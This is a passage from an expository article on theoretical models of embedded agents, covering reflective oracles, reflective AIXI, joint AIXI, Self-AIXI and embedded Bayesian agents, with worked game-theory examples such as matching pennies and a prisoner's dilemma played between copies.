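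In 2015, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, which makes this possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer in general. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Given a machine T, an input x and a number p, it must answer yes if T outputs "heads" on x with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

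The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will output heads with a probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. A definite yes or no would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs heads half the time, and the probability is exactly 1/2, where random answers are allowed. Leike and Hutter's adversarial environment also does the opposite of a prediction, so a reflective oracle removes the obstacle that prevents AIXI from being one of its own hypotheses.

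The same thing happens with two agents in a game called matching pennies. Each chooses heads or tails. Matcher wins if the choices are the same, and Mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose each consults the oracle about the other:

| Agent | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | Is Mismatcher's probability of heads above 1/2? | Heads | Tails |
| Mismatcher | Is Matcher's probability of heads above 1/2? | Tails | Heads |

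If Matcher's probability of heads were above 1/2, Mismatcher would certainly choose tails. Matcher would then do the same, which contradicts the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. Matcher's probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, which is possible only if the oracle answers Matcher's question randomly, so Mismatcher's probability is also 1/2. Without the oracle, each agent would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish.

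### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with random bits and access to a reflective oracle can produce. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, proves that the weighted mixture of these environments belongs to the same class. When some machines never finish, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs.

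The agent's policy must be in the class too, and here the oracle solves the problem of ties, one of the things that make AIXI so hard to compute. Suppose there are two actions with values between 0 and 1. Wyeth and colleagues construct a machine that outputs "left" with this probability:

    1/2 · [value of left − value of right + 1]

The probability is above 1/2 exactly when left is the better action. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2. It chooses left if the answer is yes and the other action if the answer is no. If both actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, but the agent loses nothing by following the answer.

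Reflective AIXI can therefore treat an environment that contains another reflective AIXI as an ordinary hypothesis. *Embedded Agency* explains that this works because agents and environments are all computations with access to the oracle. Reflective AIXI can also predict the other agent without running it. To find the probability of an action, it asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Twenty questions narrow it down to about one part in a million. AIXItl's candidate programs don't have time to simulate a copy of AIXItl, and they have no oracle to ask instead.

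In the main theorem about known games, players repeat a game endlessly, see each other's moves and know their own rewards. If they start with suitable beliefs over the whole class of strategies and always choose the best action, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, this means close to random play, even though such a player never needs to randomise to do its best.

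If the players don't know the rules of the game, false beliefs can keep them from exploring, just as a dogmatic prior does with AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues therefore apply the same remedy and use players that deliberately explore randomly picked environments. In any computable game, the probability that such a player's policy is close to the best reply converges to 1.

Reflective AIXI lets the twins predict each other, but it doesn't solve the problem of identification. Each agent's action is still a free input to its environment programs, so two reflective AIXIs both defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, just as two AIXItls do.

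Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Roughly, a program can guess a table of the oracle's answers and run the machines with those answers. If the table is inconsistent and the program runs the machines for long enough, some machine will produce an output with a higher probability than the table allows, so the program can reject the table and try another. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI, and they call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach.

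It still provides no deadline, so if the algorithm is stopped after t steps, its guess at the oracle's answers isn't guaranteed to be good. Wyeth and Hutter describe the unlimited computing power as a serious limitation and say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent that already knows every consequence of its beliefs has no use for a faster program.

### Joint AIXI and actions as evidence

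The most direct way to remove the free input is to use Solomonoff's original method, which predicts a single sequence. The agent applies the universal mixture to the whole history in order, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on, so each program has to predict the actions as well as the percepts. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and reflective AIXI was partly a response to that assumption. Wyeth and Hutter were apparently the first to analyse such an agent in detail, under the name joint AIXI.

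Joint AIXI plans as AIXI does, but it predicts each percept by conditioning on the history and on its own latest action. This shifts weight toward programs that gave the action a higher probability, so the agent's choice becomes evidence about the world.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, and the agent gives each a probability of 1/2:

| Hypothesis | Probability that the agent presses left | Reward |
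|---|---|---|
| Generous world | 90% | 1 for either button |
| Stingy world | 10% | 0 for either button |

AIXI values both buttons at 1/2, since neither affects the reward. Joint AIXI calculates that if it presses left, it is probably in the generous world, so left is worth 0.9 and right only 0.1. It presses left because doing so is evidence of a high reward, even though it doesn't cause the reward. This is called evidential decision theory. AIXI follows causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of an action.

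Joint AIXI applies this reasoning only to actions it has already taken along the branch it is considering. It doesn't use the later actions it plans as evidence when it predicts the next percept, which Wyeth and Hutter call arguably short-sighted.

### An environment that copies the action

How well does joint AIXI learn? Wyeth and Hutter test this with perhaps the simplest environment there is. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward:

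    e_k = a_k

AIXI's mixture contains a short program that copies its input. This program predicts every percept correctly and keeps its weight whatever the agent does, so the mixture always assigns the whole sequence of percepts a probability at least equal to that weight.

For joint AIXI, the corresponding probability falls to 0 for some infinite sequence of actions. The agent may see a million percepts that match its actions and still not become permanently confident that the next one will match. The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predicting selected digits of a sequence. If every second digit repeats the one before it and the remaining digits are chosen adversarially, the universal mixture can fail to learn the repetition.

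This happens because every hypothesis in joint AIXI must predict actions as well as percepts. A program that predicts percepts by copying therefore loses weight whenever it predicts the actions poorly. No program in the mixture predicts the malicious actions well enough for the copying rule to keep its weight.

Because some programs stop, the probabilities the mixture gives to 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff normalisation corrects this by dividing each probability by their sum. If the mixture gives 0.6 to the correct percept, 0.01 to the wrong one and nothing to the rest, the normalised probability of the correct percept is 0.6/0.61, or about 98%.

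Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this correction, the probability of the correct next percept converges to 1 in any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. This includes the copying environment with the malicious actions. The uncorrected mixture's probability for the wrong digit therefore also goes to 0 in that case. Its only failure is missing probability, which Martin and colleagues interpreted as the agent's expectation of death. So joint AIXI could repeatedly expect that the next percept might never arrive.

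The positive result doesn't guarantee any particular speed of learning. It also doesn't cover random environments, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to them. For AIXI's own mixture, fast convergence on the actions the agent takes is a standard result, whether or not the environment is random. Wyeth and Hutter see the difficulty of proving anything similar for joint AIXI as a justification for Hutter's original decision to treat actions separately.

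In the negative result, somebody other than the agent chooses the actions, so the result doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail when choosing its own. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's policy lies outside its own hypotheses, so there is no obvious guarantee about which actions it will take. The malicious sequence has to be incomputable. This alone doesn't rule it out, because joint AIXI's policy is incomputable too, but there is no evidence that the agent would ever produce it. In the copying environment, the agent might press 1, receive a reward of 1 and carry on. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments.

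### Self-AIXI and uncertainty about one's own policy

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own actions without using them as evidence about the world. It has a mixture over environments, which learns from percepts, and a separate mixture over policies the agent might be following, which learns from its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the agent as choosing an action by estimating how much reward it would get if it took that action now and afterwards behaved as its policy mixture predicts.

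This replaces AIXI's assumption that every later action will be the best one. In a variant of the gemstone example, the uncut stone sells for 3 and the finished stone for 10, but a half-cut stone sells for only 1. Suppose the agent expects to finish the job with probability c and otherwise to sell the stone half-cut. Starting to cut is then worth

    10c + 1 · (1 − c) = 1 + 9c

This is more than 3 only if c is above 2/9, or about 22%. An agent less confident in itself than that should sell the stone now. AIXItl can't reason this way, and its candidate Cutter may claim a value of up to 10 even if AIXItl usually abandons such projects.

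Self-AIXI plans only one action ahead, while AIXI searches a full tree of futures. The agent takes the best action according to its predictions, and its policy mixture learns to predict that it will do so. The next choice then improves on predicted behaviour that already includes one-step planning, so the planning accumulates. MuZero, a program that learns to play board games, uses a similar method of improving on its own predicted play. Catt and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's.

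One of those assumptions is that the policy mixture contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The 2023 paper didn't show that any suitable mixture does. Wyeth and colleagues later used reflective oracles to construct one that does, as did *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, but these constructions require unlimited computing power.

Self-prediction might help the robot in the nuclear disaster site, where radiation corrupts its memory. An agent that predicts its own actions could notice that it has behaved erratically in the dangerous rooms before, expect to do so again and stay out. To learn this, the robot would need to survive a few visits and remember them. None of the theorems covers this case, because they assume that the agent's actions follow its decision rule, and corrupted memory would violate that assumption.

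Self-AIXI is still dualist in one respect: it starts by treating its policy and its environment as independent, and its two mixtures never exchange information. It therefore learns nothing about another agent's action from its own, no matter how strong the evidence is that both run the same program.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, combines the two mixtures into one. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates its belief in a universe λ twice in every cycle:

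    after action a_k:   multiply the weight of λ by the probability λ gave to a_k
    after percept e_k:  multiply the weight of λ by the probability λ gave to e_k

Then it rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Joint AIXI also learns this way, but it fails to meet a requirement that Meulemans and colleagues add. The agent's beliefs must contain a grain of truth about the entire universe, including the policy that the agent actually follows. If they do, its predictions of both its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth.

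The agent must also give every possible action a nonzero probability after every history. Otherwise, it would run into the division by zero that *Embedded Agency* described. Including one universe that produces everything at random is enough to prevent this.

An agent with such beliefs can plan in two ways. A full planner uses only its predictions of percepts and assumes, like AIXI, that it will choose all its later actions well. A k-step planner looks k actions ahead and then relies on its predictions of its own actions, as Self-AIXI does with k = 1.

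Unlike in Self-AIXI, beliefs about the agent can be linked to beliefs about its surroundings. Simplicity is one reason to link them. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to write down, describing two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore strongly favours copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior always contains some link of this kind. An agent that starts without any such link acts just like a conventional agent with the corresponding beliefs.

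### Meeting a copy of oneself

The link changes what happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Two embedded agents with identical programs play repeatedly for the same rewards as AIXItl's twins. For simplicity, each maximizes only its reward in the current round. At the start, each assigns some probability to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

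If the other player's move is fixed, defecting earns the agent 1 more than cooperating. The other player's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent, whatever the agent does. If s is the agent's current probability that it faces a copy, choosing to cooperate raises the probability that the other player cooperates by s. The agent therefore cooperates if 2s is greater than 1, that is, if it thinks it more likely than not that it faces a copy.

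Suppose s starts at 10%. The agents defect, and their moves match. Copies always match, while a policy from the pool might have done something else, so each match raises s. If the chance that a policy from the pool would have defected every time halves with each of the first few rounds, the agents' beliefs develop like this:

| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance for a policy from the pool | Belief in a copy | Next move |
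|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 31% | Defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 47% | Defect |
| 4 | 1/16 | 64% | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate in every round from the fifth on. One agent's move does not cause the other's in any universe. Each agent treats its own choice as evidence about which universe it is in, and in the universes with a copy, the copy makes the same choice.

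AIXItl can also learn to cooperate with its twin, but only after enough rounds in which their moves match, and only by adopting the false hypothesis that the twin copies its move. An embedded agent that starts out thinking its opponent is probably a copy of itself cooperates in the first round. If a program that always defects later replaced the copy, the embedded agent would lose one round. It would then know from the mismatched moves that its opponent was not an exact copy, and would switch to defecting.

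Whether the agents cooperate depends on their initial beliefs. If 20% of the pool consisted of policies that always defect, the chance in the second column could never fall below 1/5. With a starting belief of 10%, s could then never rise above 36%, and two identical agents would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes supports a high starting belief in copies. This is an argument for choosing certain priors, but their convergence theorem doesn't require such priors.

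That theorem says that embedded agents in repeated games approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection between twins both qualify. The beliefs only have to be right about the actions the agents take. An agent might cooperate forever with a stranger because it wrongly believes that its own defection would coincide with the stranger's, and it would never discover the mistake. In the generous and stingy worlds, the same kind of reasoning could lead an agent to prefer a useless button.

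All this requires a class of universes that contains the agents reasoning about it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two constructions, one using reflective oracles and the other using a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists. They consider their agents a useful theoretical model of current AI systems built on sequence models, which also predict actions and observations together. Neither construction limits the agent's computing time. An embedded agent with only t steps per cycle would face the same difficulty as AIXItl's candidates and would have to recognise a copy of itself without simulating it in full.
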